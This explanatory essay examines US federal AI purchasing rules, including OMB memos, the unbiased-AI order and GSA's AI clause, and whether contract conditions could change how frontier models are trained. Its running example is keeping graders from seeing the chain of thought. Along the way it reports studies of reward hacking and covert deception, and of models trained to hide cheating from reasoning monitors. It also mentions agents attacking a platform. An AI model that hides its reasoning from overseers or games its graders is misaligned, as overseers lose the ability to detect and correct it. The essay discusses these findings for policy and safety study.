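# Government purchasing conditions and how frontier AI models are trained

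## How a purchasing condition could reach a model's training

Governments buy access to AI through contracts with purchasing conditions, which are terms the seller must accept to make the sale. These terms often serve purposes beyond the purchase itself. For example, American federal contracts have for decades included rules on contractors' wages, and more recently on the security of their computer networks. In the 2020s governments began to write conditions for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a developer sells to many customers at once.

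A government buyer can fairly easily specify what a frontier AI model should do, or ask for paperwork about it. It is much less clear whether the buyer can change how the developer trains the model. The hard case, and the one that matters most for safety, is a training practice that burdens the developer and is meant to make scheming less likely. A model schemes when it pursues aims its developer did not intend and hides this from the people who oversee it.

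### Training, dispositions and scheming

A developer begins with pre-training, in which software has a neural network predict each next fragment of an enormous body of text and adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) to reduce the errors. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour, including what it refuses to do. Developers also increasingly look to post-training for gains in capability, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026 as summarised in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, so a condition on post-training would apply to a part of training that developers compete on.

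Much of post-training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a program that runs tests or another language model that reads the attempt. The developer chooses the tasks and the scoring but doesn't write the resulting behaviour directly, and the model learns to do whatever scores well, including things nobody wanted. For example, if the tests for a coding task check only part of what the code should do, the model can learn to pass the tests without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking.

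Training gives a model dispositions, or lasting tendencies to behave in certain ways, that can extend well beyond the tasks it was trained on. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes an experiment in which researchers at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, mixed a small share of scenarios rewarding traits such as truthfulness into ordinary reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, and the traits held up better against hostile prompts and harmful retraining. These are a developer's results on its own model, but they suggest that a buyer might care about training because it determines some of the model's behavior before delivery.

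Scheming would be the worst such disposition to receive unawares. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) offers the comparison of a stock trader who breaks the law to earn more and covers the tracks; from outside, the trader looks both honest and unusually good at the job. With Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, OpenAI measured "covert actions", meaning the deliberate withholding or distortion of information relevant to a task. It then trained two models to reason about a written anti-scheming specification before acting. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in the model o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Part of the fall may only reflect models that had become better at recognising a test, and rare serious failures remained. Nor has the wider problem gone away. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly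 because internal tests found more deception than in its predecessor, as the commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, relays from the Wall Street Journal. (Deception in a test is not yet scheming, which also requires a hidden aim.)

### An example: graders that do not see the reasoning

One training practice can carry the whole question: during reinforcement learning, automated graders do not see the chain of thought.

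The chain of thought is the written reasoning that many current models produce before an answer. Training normally scores only the final answer, so the only pressure on the reasoning is to help reach a good one. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares this reasoning to a private space in which a person can think without punishment. Plans to misbehave therefore often appear in it in plain language. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), whose authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, cites phrases as blunt as "Let's hack". Overseers can use a monitor, usually a second model, to read the reasoning and raise an alarm.

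Suppose the grader also reads the model's reasoning. If the model writes that it will fake a test result and then does so, the grader sees the plan and lowers the score. The model could score higher next time either by no longer faking results or by faking them without writing about it. Nothing in the procedure itself favours honesty over concealment, so a developer who rewards reasoning that looks clean may end up with a model that still fakes results.

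In 2025, Korbak and colleagues warned that direct supervision of a model's reasoning "might" make it a less faithful record, and called for more research. By October 2026, Yan and Hewitt (2026) could cite five studies in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* in which training against a monitor made reasoning less useful to monitors. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model to pass the coding tests it could see while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. The version they chose to study cheated on 86.3% of problems, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. They chose that version because it concealed its cheating so well, so the figures show that this can happen but not how often it does.

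Evidence from commercial models is milder. OpenAI found that its graders had accidentally seen the chain of thought during parts of the training of several released models. Redwood Research, a safety research group that saw OpenAI's draft, reports in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts for one of them, GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also reports that Anthropic had made a similar mistake in 8% of training episodes for three of its models. Redwood's reviewer mostly accepted OpenAI's conclusion that the damage was probably small, and estimated a roughly 3% chance that the models had learned to leave worrying aims out of their reasoning. That estimate is a guess, and the review explains that outsiders can't do much better. Large developers use so much reinforcement learning that even a small fraction of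 it may exceed the amounts used in most published experiments, and the true amount is commercially sensitive.

Blind graders are also not enough by themselves. Yan and Hewitt trained three open models with flawed rewards computed from the output alone, so no grader saw the reasoning. The models still learned to cheat while their reasoning continued to discuss the task as stated, and a monitor flagged only 18% of the cheating on average. Redwood likewise warns against focusing too much on this single practice, since other leaks may matter more. The narrower case for blind graders is that they remove one known incentive to conceal, at a point in training where the developer has a clear choice.

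*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI listed the practice among its guidelines for reinforcement learning on 29 September 2026. The company described the guidelines as best practices that it expected to revise, and as part of a longer effort to justify each training run with a documented safety case. This is not a claim that every run already complies.

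### Why a developer might not do it

A grader that cannot see the model's reasoning misses information that is useful for training. Korbak and colleagues note that supervising the reasoning steps could help with tasks whose final answers are hard to evaluate, and might even make models safer. For these reasons, they stop short of urging a firm commitment not to supervise the reasoning.

Cost pushes developers in the same direction. Long reasoning takes more computing power every time a customer uses the model, so developers have reason to reward brevity. When Anwar and colleagues trained a model to reason more briefly, its monitorability on a set of science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on a four-point scale. OpenAI described a related "monitorability tax" in a 2025 study. A smaller model that reasons at length can be easier to monitor than a large one that reasons briefly, but using it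 means giving up some capability or using more computing power. Reputation matters as well. Korbak and colleagues expect developers to face pressure to make the reasoning look safe if customers can read it.

Stricter safety requirements can also delay a developer's work. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company tightened its research environments, which caused significant costs and delays, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), and its expanded monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing it covered. OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the new requirements slow its releases. A developer that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not. OpenAI has used this argument to support common standards, which it believes would keep careful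 firms from being disadvantaged, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

Those delays and the 20% come from containment and monitoring. Withholding some text from a grader probably burdens a developer far less, although the accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that doing it reliably takes substantial engineering. This makes the example an easy test for purchasing conditions. If they cannot secure blind graders, they are unlikely to secure anything that delays a developer by months.

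### How the US government buys

If officials in Washington wanted to require blind graders, the condition would have to pass through a long series of documents before it bound anyone who trains a model.

Statutes take precedence over other federal purchasing rules. Through them, Congress decides what agencies may spend, sets the basic rules of competition, and gives the President some power to set purchasing policy. The President can use that power by issuing an executive order, which directs federal agencies but does not by itself bind a company. The Office of Management and Budget, the President's budget office, then usually tells agencies in a memo what to do and by when.

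Contracting officers, who sign contracts for the government, work mainly from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a government-wide set of standard clauses and rules for when to use them. Agencies add their own supplements. Amending the regulation normally requires a published proposal and public comment, which can take years. To act faster, an agency can approve a class deviation, which allows it to depart from the regulation for a whole category of contracts. In 2025, agencies used class deviations to apply a rewritten version of the regulation before formal rulemaking.

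A company first encounters the condition at the next step, when the agency publishes a solicitation. This document invites offers and sets out the clauses of the future contract. A vendor that signs the contract is bound by those clauses.

The vendor that signs is often not the developer, however. An agency may get a model through a reseller that handles government orders, a cloud company that hosts it, or a defense firm that builds it into a larger system. The government's clause binds the firm that signs, which is the main contractor. The duty reaches the developer only by flow-down, which means that the main contractor must put a matching term into its contract with its supplier, and each supplier must do the same until the term reaches the company that runs the training. Without flow-down, a reseller would be making a promise about another company's training, even though it cannot see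 or change the graders used there.

### Three ways to write the condition

The wording decides what the developer has to change. An output condition concerns what the delivered model does. For the example it might read:

> In the agency's acceptance tests, a monitor reading the model's chain of thought shall detect at least 90 percent of the cases in which the model cheats.

The figure is only an illustration. The agency can test compliance on its own premises, and the developer can choose how to meet the condition. That freedom is attractive while the science is unsettled, but it lets a developer train specifically for the test. A model that recognises the test may pass it but reason differently elsewhere.

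A disclosure condition makes the vendor report something about the model or how the developer made it:

> The contractor shall report the share of reinforcement-learning episodes in which an automated grader had access to the model's chain of thought.

A vendor could report 8% or 80% and fully comply with a clause that only requires reporting. Such a clause changes training only if someone acts on the reported figure, for instance an agency that prefers the vendor with the lower one. It would still have some value here because it would give vendors a reason to look for exposures, and OpenAI discovered its own only after building a system to look for them.

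A training-practice condition governs the training itself, whatever the outputs:

> The contractor shall ensure that no automated grader used in reinforcement learning of the delivered model receives the model's chain of thought.

A condition that forbids a training method is the only version that a developer would breach just by using that method, even if the model passed every test. It is also the hardest to verify from outside, since two models may behave alike in every trial the agency runs even though graders read the reasoning of only one during training. It also writes a rule about the method into a contract while researchers still disagree about the method.

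### What has to hold

For any of these sentences to alter a training run, several things must be true together:

1. The government has legal authority to impose the condition.
2. A clause names the practice precisely enough to settle whether a given training run complies, and flow-down carries it to the developer.
3. The sales at stake are worth more to the developer than the practice costs, in money, time and capability.
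4. Someone can check whether the developer kept the promise.
5. A broken promise brings a penalty that the developer would rather avoid.
6. The developer applies the practice to the model it sells to everyone, and not only to the government's copy.

Every link must hold for the condition to affect training. If the government has no means of checking compliance, a large contract gets it only a signed promise. If the sale is trivial, even a perfectly drafted clause gives the developer a reason to decline it. The last link is easy to overlook. A developer can make a separate version for government customers and leave the commercial model as it was. For blind graders, this could mean a second round of reinforcement learning from the same pre-trained base. Whether that is cheaper than changing the main model depends on how much the practice costs and how large the government's orders are.

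Even when all six hold, a clause may change little if the developer already follows the practice. OpenAI has at least announced the practice, so a clause would mostly turn a guideline that the company can revise at will into a duty owed to a customer. That might still help, since the known exposures at OpenAI and Anthropic were accidents, and a contractual penalty gives a company one more reason to look for them.

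## What the federal AI purchasing memos of 2024 and 2025 ask about training

The Office of Management and Budget issued two general memos on AI in 2024 and replaced both in April 2025. These memos set the basic rules for how federal agencies use and buy AI, so a condition on training would likely appear there first.

All four memos instruct agencies, not vendors, so "must" in a purchasing memo usually means that an official has to put a term into a contract. Officials have little freedom under "must" and a good deal under "should", and they can cite "where practicable" as a reason to drop a term that vendors resist.

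### The two memos of 2024

Shalanda Young, then the budget office's director, issued the first memo, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024) was addressed to the executive departments, including the military ones, and the independent regulatory agencies. It did not cover AI used as a component of a national security system, a legal category that roughly includes systems for intelligence work, military command and weapons. It also exempted intelligence agencies from its minimum practices for managing risk.

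Those minimum practices applied to AI whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions affecting people's rights or safety. Agencies had to assess and test such AI by 1 December 2024 or stop using it. Each agency had 60 days to appoint a Chief AI Officer, who could grant waivers. The assessment had to record where the training data came from, and an agency that could not get the data had to obtain "sufficient descriptive information from the vendor". The section on procurement contained only recommendations.

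The purchasing memo itself was M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024). It is dated 24 September 2024, and the White House announced it on 3 October (*OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government*, 2024). The memo again excluded national security systems, and this time exempted the intelligence agencies from all of its requirements. Agencies had until 1 November to identify contracts that supported rights-impacting or safety-impacting uses, and until 1 December to bring them into compliance. For other AI purchases, the memo applied to solicitations issued from 23 March 2025.

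The memo's strictest terms on training concerned "general use enterprise-wide generative AI", which would include a chat assistant bought for a whole department. Contracts for such systems had to require the vendor to document how the developer trained and evaluated the model, including the data, the labour behind the data, the computing power and the architecture. Vendors also had to make "best efforts" to filter known child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images out of their training data. Another term required documentation of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Young encouraged agencies to have that documentation cover nine categories of risk. A footnote to one of them mentions deceptive behaviour by AI systems and misaligned goals, which is the closest the memo came to discussing scheming.

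The budget office rescinded M-24-18 on 3 April 2025, eleven days after it began to apply to ordinary purchases. It had applied to new contracts for rights-impacting or safety-impacting uses since December. Even a vendor that took the terms seriously could hardly have changed a training run in that time.

### The replacements of April 2025

Russell Vought, the budget office's director under President Trump, issued both replacements on the same day. M-25-21, reproduced in AGORA's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), covers how agencies use AI and keeps the exemption for national security systems. It replaces the old rights and safety labels with one "high-impact" category, according to the White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025). Agencies had 365 days to document minimum practices for high-impact uses, according to the law firm Wiley's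 *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. Chief AI Officers can still grant waivers.

M-25-22, the memo on purchases, was issued as *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025). It applied to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, 180 days after the memo, and to renewals and options exercised from then on. It gave agencies 270 days to update their internal procedures. It gave the General Services Administration, which runs purchasing arrangements for the whole government, 200 days to build a shared repository that may include standard contract clauses. In May 2026, the OECD's AI policy database entry, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2026), still described the memo in the present tense.

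The exemptions again cover intelligence agencies and national security systems. Both purchasing memos also exclude any "common commercial product" with embedded AI. Vought gives the example of an ordinary word processor that uses AI to suggest text. Thousands of officials could therefore use a frontier model inside office software without the memo's terms applying to it.

The table sets out the provisions that come closest to the making of a model, with the operative verbs in quotation marks.

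| Subject | 2024 memos | 2025 memos | Kind of condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on agency data | Best practice: the contract "should permanently prohibit" it without consent | Agency procedures "should" ensure a permanent ban; contracts "must" match the procedures | Training-practice |
| Abuse imagery in training data | Enterprise generative AI contracts "must" require best efforts to filter it | No counterpart in M-25-22 | Training-practice |
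| Training on the agency's test data | Agencies "should ensure, as appropriate," that vendors do not | Agencies, "where practicable, are encouraged" to check | Training-practice |
| Origin of training data | Agencies "should" obtain information when buying | Agencies, "where practicable, are encouraged" to document it | Disclosure |
| How the developer trained the model | Enterprise generative AI contracts "must" require documentation | Agencies are "encouraged, where appropriate," to seek documentation that aids transparency | Disclosure |
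| New AI features | Officials "should" require advance notice | Agencies "should consider, where relevant," requiring it | Disclosure |
| Testing by the agency | Terms "must" allow regular evaluation in rights-impacting and safety-impacting uses | Terms "must" allow it in AI contracts, where applicable | Output |
| Correcting bad behaviour | Agencies "should consider" requiring fixes, "such as retraining the model" | Agencies are "encouraged" to require fixes, with no mention of retraining | Output |
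| Lock-in to one vendor | Contracts "must, where relevant and practicable," guard against it | Contracts "must", where applicable, address it | Mostly none: rights, portability and pricing |
| American AI | No such preference in M-24-18 | "Policy" to maximise use of AI developed and produced in the United States | None: concerns place, not method |

Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* describes the 2025 guidance on using AI as similar to what it replaced. The same is true of much of the purchasing guidance, including agency testing and protection against lock-in, but less true of what it says about training. The 2025 version dropped the whole section on enterprise generative AI, including the documentation and filtering duties. It also dropped a provision requiring agencies, to the greatest extent practicable, to write contract terms under which vendors report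 serious AI incidents within 72 hours or another period suited to their severity. A smaller change is that contracts could not stop agencies from disclosing test results under the 2024 guidance, whereas the 2025 version protects only internal disclosure.

### Whether the memos already govern training

Three rows of the table are conditions on training practice, which gives some support to the claim that federal purchasing already governs training. But the claim is much weaker given what those conditions would require a developer to do.

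The firmest rule still in force concerns the government's own data. If an employee at a benefits agency pastes a draft decision into a chat assistant and gets back a clearer version, the vendor might keep both texts and use them to train its next commercial model unless the contract addresses this. Under Vought's 2025 memo, agency procedures should ensure that contracts permanently prohibit such use without the agency's explicit consent, and contracts must follow those procedures. In 2024 the ban was only one item in a list of best practices, so the new administration tightened the rule.

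A vendor would breach this term by putting the employee's text into a training set, even if the resulting model behaved perfectly. But the term excludes only one source of data. A developer could let its graders read every chain of thought during reinforcement learning and still comply. The term also applies to publicly or commercially available models, so a vendor could apparently train a government-only version on agency data. It may occasionally hinder safety work. If a model misled an official, the developer would need the agency's consent before using that transcript to train the behaviour out of its commercial model.

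An agency would also have trouble detecting a breach. The monitoring terms in M-25-22 cover a system's performance, risks and effectiveness, but none of them lets the agency examine the training set.

The condition on test data is similar. A good score means little if the model has already trained on the test questions, so Young advised agencies to make sure that vendors were not training on the test data. M-25-21 keeps this advice. Vought adds a more practical safeguard by saying that the vendor should have no access to the agency's evaluation data. Both measures protect the output test but do not restrict the rest of training.

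The abandoned filtering duty went further because it required a specific step in the developer's work. A vendor that skipped the filtering would have been in breach even if its model never produced an abusive image. So the budget office was willing, at least in 2024, to set conditions on how developers prepare training data for models they sell to everyone. I would be cautious about applying this precedent more broadly.

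Developers can check their files against an existing database of known abuse material, and hardly anyone defends keeping such material. The contract also asked only for best efforts. Blind graders have none of these advantages, because there is no outside database to check against and researchers still disagree about the practice.

Both purchasing memos also steer officials away from conditions on how vendors do the work. Vought strongly encourages "performance-based" buying, partly to avoid "overly-limiting requirements". In this approach, the agency describes the result it needs and the vendor decides how to achieve it. A performance-based contract could quite easily require a monitor to catch 90 percent of a model's cheating. A ban on showing graders the chain of thought would fit badly because it restricts the vendor's method, although the memo doesn't forbid such a ban.

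### The case for documentation

The best argument that the memos still influence training is that disclosure can lead vendors to change it. A vendor that must describe its training has to find out what happened during it, and the accidental exposures at OpenAI show that developers do not always know. If the vendor finds something embarrassing, it may prefer to fix the process before a customer reads about it.

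The 2024 texts offer some support for this argument. Young suggested that agencies "may consider requesting" training logs detailed enough to reproduce or verify the training of a delivered model. Such logs could in principle show what the graders received. Even Vought's 2025 memo, in a footnote on lock-in, lists "robust documentation regarding decisions related to foundational model development" among the things agencies can use to compare offers. An agency could read that as permission to favour a vendor that explains its reinforcement learning, although the footnote is meant to make switching vendors easier.

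Documentation requirements change only what the buyer asks about. In a footnote on what vendors might document, Young lists the size and sources of the data, who labelled it, the duration of training and its carbon emissions, but not rewards or graders. A vendor could have answered every item without checking whether graders saw the chain of thought. Resellers might not know the answer anyway, and M-24-18 allowed for this by seeking information about the underlying model only "to the extent it is available to the vendor". For general documentation, Young pointed agencies to model cards and system cards, which are summaries that large developers already publish. A requirement that a vendor can meet by forwarding an existing document is unlikely to change how the developer trains.

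Disclosure might have more effect if an agency asked directly how often graders had read the model's reasoning and gave vendors credit for a low figure. The 2025 memo allows this but does not require it. M-26-04, the budget office's later memo on unbiased AI, adds other requirements for vendors.

### How agencies applied the memos

Under M-24-10, each agency had to publish a compliance plan within 180 days or declare that it did not use covered AI. The Small Business Administration posted its *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024) on a page last updated on 2 October 2024. Agencies also had to list their uses of AI every year, except for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. These records show how an agency organises its oversight, but they are poor evidence about training, because a plan describes what the agency intends to do and an inventory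 describes where it uses AI. Finding out whether a memo affected a developer would require the contracts and a record of what the developer changed after signing.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, found that AI guidance added to existing purchasing rules can confuse agencies and vendors, particularly about when in a purchase the risk assessments should happen. It describes the 2025 approach to AI use as more flexible and more agency-driven. Under that approach, one agency could ask a developer detailed questions about a training run while another agency buying the same model asks none.

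## The unbiased AI order and the contract clause that followed

The general purchasing memos of 2024 and 2025 hardly addressed the character of a model. But on 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It directs agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs, the kind of model behind chat assistants) that are "developed in accordance with" two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order's opening section justifies this on the grounds that ideology built into a model can distort its output, and names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as one of the most destructive examples.

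Both principles describe dispositions, so the order is a live test of whether a buyer can get one by asking for it.

### From the order to the budget office's memo

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into instructions on 11 December 2025 with memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The truth-seeking principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The neutrality principle requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas".

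Most of this concerns the model's outputs, which an agency could test by asking it questions. But the neutrality principle includes one sentence about developers, who may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. Suppose a model gives more favorable answers about one party's tax plan than the other's. The developer encoded that slant intentionally if it came from instructions to the people who rated answers during post-training, but not if it came from the mix of text on the internet. The answers could look the same in both cases, so an agency would need to know about the training to determine where the slant came from.

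The exception for visible judgments also makes the ban close to a disclosure rule. According to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), vendors can show neutrality with system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's text), specifications, evaluations or other documents. A developer that openly publishes a contested guideline could arguably keep it.

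M-26-04 applies to every LLM solicitation or order that an agency issued after 11 December 2025. Where practicable, agencies should also add the requirements to existing contracts before they exercise an option to extend. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures and give staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles.

Every solicitation for an LLM must request four things:

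- the acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card;
- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides;
- a way to send feedback about outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough.

A large developer already publishes nearly all of this, and it decides for itself how much the cards reveal about training.

Agencies may also ask for enhanced disclosures if the planned use warrants them. One group of these is titled "Pre-Training and Post-Training Activities", but only one of its six items directly concerns training methods. That item covers actions that affect the factuality of outputs and their grounding in sources. The others cover system prompts, content filters, red-teaming for bias, any training or development outside the United States, and changes made to satisfy another government's regulations. Agencies can separately request the results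 and methods of the vendor's bias tests, details of the controls available to customers, and a list of changes a reseller made to someone else's model.

Any extra request should focus on actions directly relevant to the two principles. An official who wanted to know how often graders had read the chain of thought would therefore have to argue that the answer bears on truthfulness. That argument would be a stretch, but it has some basis, since a model that learns to hide its reasoning from a monitor may also mislead a user.

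OMB also advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, compelling vendors to disclose "sensitive technical data, such as specific model weights". Withholding weights does little to hinder anyone checking a training practice, because weights don't record what the graders saw. The broader phrase is more of an obstacle, because training logs do record this and a developer could well argue that they are sensitive technical data too.

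Under the memo, agencies should label the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, which supports terminating the contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the White House text of the order, if the agency terminates the contract after giving the vendor a reasonable period to fix the problem, the vendor also pays the cost of taking the system out of service.

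The memo exempts national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. It also excludes AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration, and models under free open-source licences, though agencies should still do their own checks on the open-source models. It covers some embedded models that M-25-22 does not, because agencies must request information about an LLM even when it is part of another software product. The memo lapses on 11 December 2027 unless the OMB director extends it, so a developer that dislikes the terms might be able to wait until they expire.

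The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* calls the guidance relatively limited because it bars no particular model and mainly makes vendors supply information. That seems right for the disclosure provisions. But the memo also requires contract terms on compliance with the principles themselves, and it leaves the wording of those terms to the agencies.

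### Three versions of one clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) has tried hardest to write that wording. It runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts from which agencies can order. Its AI clause is numbered GSAR 552.239-7001, after GSA's supplement to the federal purchasing rules, and has gone through three versions.

GSA released the first on 6 March 2026 as *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. It required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a system "is developed and monitored" in line with the principles. GSA otherwise copied OMB's language closely, but it added DEI, which OMB had left out, as an example of a dogma. It also dropped the exception for judgments that the user can see. Finally, it placed the ban on encoding ideology on the contractor instead of the developer, so a reseller would have promised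 not to encode ideology in a model even though only the developer could do so.

GSA published the second draft, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), on 17 June 2026. It was stricter about bias. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* reports that GSA removed the words "commercial efforts", so contractors had to "ensure" compliance. The draft also prohibited introducing partisan or ideological bias through training data, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), system prompts or other configuration, according to a legal commentary published by Mondaq (2026).

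The June draft went further than any of the other texts in restricting how vendors train models. A vendor that fine-tuned a model on deliberately slanted examples would apparently have breached the draft even if the agency's tests had missed the slant.

GSA issued the final version as a class deviation on 28 September 2026, effective 19 October. It reduces the bias terms to a single duty, quoted in FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The contractor must use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" so that it prioritizes accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when answering factual questions, and acknowledges uncertainty. The phrase "unbiased AI principles" is mostly gone, and so is the ban on embedding partisan judgments.

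The federal clause now in force uses the verb "train", which makes it partly a condition on how models are trained. But it states a purpose for training without specifying a method. One developer might change its data to improve accuracy, another might change its rewards, and a third might do nothing new because it already trains for accuracy to please its commercial customers. All three could plausibly claim to have made reasonable efforts.

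The same "reasonable efforts" wording would be a poor way to require blind graders, which do not see the model's chain of thought. If a clause required "reasonable efforts to train the model so that monitors can read its reasoning", a developer could show its graders every chain of thought and still argue that it had pursued the goal in other ways. The clause would need to explicitly forbid showing graders the chain of thought.

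The March draft also had a term that could conflict with a model's trained refusals. It said an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's discretionary policies. GSA added that the term should not be read as requiring the vendor to retrain the model or alter its weights.

If an official asks for an analysis of a protest movement, a filter outside the model might block the request, or the model might decline because post-training rewarded it for declining such requests. The vendor can switch off the filter without changing the model, but the trained refusal would remain. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* accordingly reads the term as targeting system prompts, filters and restrictions on use, and connects it to the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic accept any lawful use of its model. So where the draft conflicted with a trained disposition,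 GSA expressly declined to ask for different training.

The remaining terms changed in both directions. The March column below comes from GSA's own text, the June column mainly from Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) and Holland & Knight (2026), and the final column from FedScoop and Mondaq.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
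| Purchases covered | Any AI capability | LLMs that process government data, unless incidental to the purchase | LLMs that are a "material feature" and receive or produce government data |
| Standard for the bias terms | "Commercial efforts" to ensure compliance | "Ensure" compliance | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
| Companies behind the contractor | Contractor answers for every service provider | Four flow-down clauses, one of them for LLM developers | Flow-down to subcontractors that handle government data |
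| Suspension of use | Until the vendor fixes performance issues | Until the vendor fixes performance issues | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs after termination | Reasonable costs, no cap | Capped | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

### Testing, notice and penalties

The testing provisions are the strongest tool GSA gave itself. Under the final clause, as quoted by FedScoop, the government may run automated assessments of a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". That list is broad enough to cover a test for covert actions or other signs of scheming, and an agency could add one without new regulation.

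In the March draft, the government's benchmarks and methods counted as government data, which the government had no obligation to reveal. This secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train for the test. It also makes a failed result hard to use, because a developer that learns only that its model scored badly on "bias" doesn't know which behaviour to change.

When a system reasons or takes several steps before answering, the clause requires it to make available a summary of the steps it records. The clause specifies that this summary is not an explanation of the model's internal reasoning, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. An agency that wanted to monitor the model's reasoning would therefore see less than the full chain of thought, and could miss the blunt admissions of cheating that make the full chain so useful.

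Contractors also have seven calendar days to report a material change that materially increases output bias, weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or degrades performance or truthfulness. The duty to report therefore depends on the change's effects. OpenAI concluded that its accidental exposure of reasoning to graders probably did little damage, so it would probably have had nothing to report under this wording, whereas a duty to report the exposure itself would have covered the incident.

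Suspension may worry vendors more than the financial penalty. The final text lets the government suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft tied suspension to unresolved performance issues. An agency can therefore stop using a model it distrusts without first proving how the developer trained it. A vendor that loses a $1 million order for cause would owe at most $250,000 in decommissioning costs, which is a real risk for a small reseller but trivial for a frontier developer.

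### When the contractor did not train the model

When GSA added ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to its catalogue in August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were also offering their models to agencies through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud platforms, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. OMB acknowledges in M-26-04 that what such intermediaries can disclose or change depends on whether the developer will cooperate.

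GSA first proposed holding contractors responsible for their suppliers. *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026), republished by Mondaq, gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company gets its model under click-through terms it cannot negotiate, but the March draft would have made it responsible for the model's compliance with every provision. Even after the June revision, Jenner & Block warned that some AI providers might not know they were supporting a federal contract.

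The June draft included a flow-down clause written to reach the companies that design and train models. GSA dropped that structure in September. The final clause flows down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor AI for the contract, but only to the extent that they handle government data. Bruce Andrews, Nvidia's chief external affairs officer, had asked for this over the summer, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," according to FedScoop.

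This makes good sense for data security. A company that never receives an agency's files can't leak them. It works poorly for a condition on training. Take three ways of supplying the same model:

- The developer runs the model on its own servers and receives the agency's prompts. Flow-down reaches it.
- A cloud company runs a copy in a closed government region, and the developer never sees a prompt. Flow-down reaches the cloud company but apparently not the developer.
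- An integrator downloads a model with public weights and runs it on the agency's own machines. The developer may not know that the agency exists.

The same people could have trained the model in the same way in all three cases, but whether the clause binds them depends on who operates the servers.

The main contractor must still make "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" the model. A reseller does no training, so its efforts can hardly go beyond choosing a suitable model, setting it up well and asking the developer for assurances. The main contractor must also use best efforts to vet its subcontractors. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* lists flow-down terms, subcontractor attestations and records of the vetting as the ways to demonstrate compliance. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) cautions that contractors may remain responsible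 even for a model they don't control. That gives them a reason to press developers for better terms, although a small reseller has little bargaining power.

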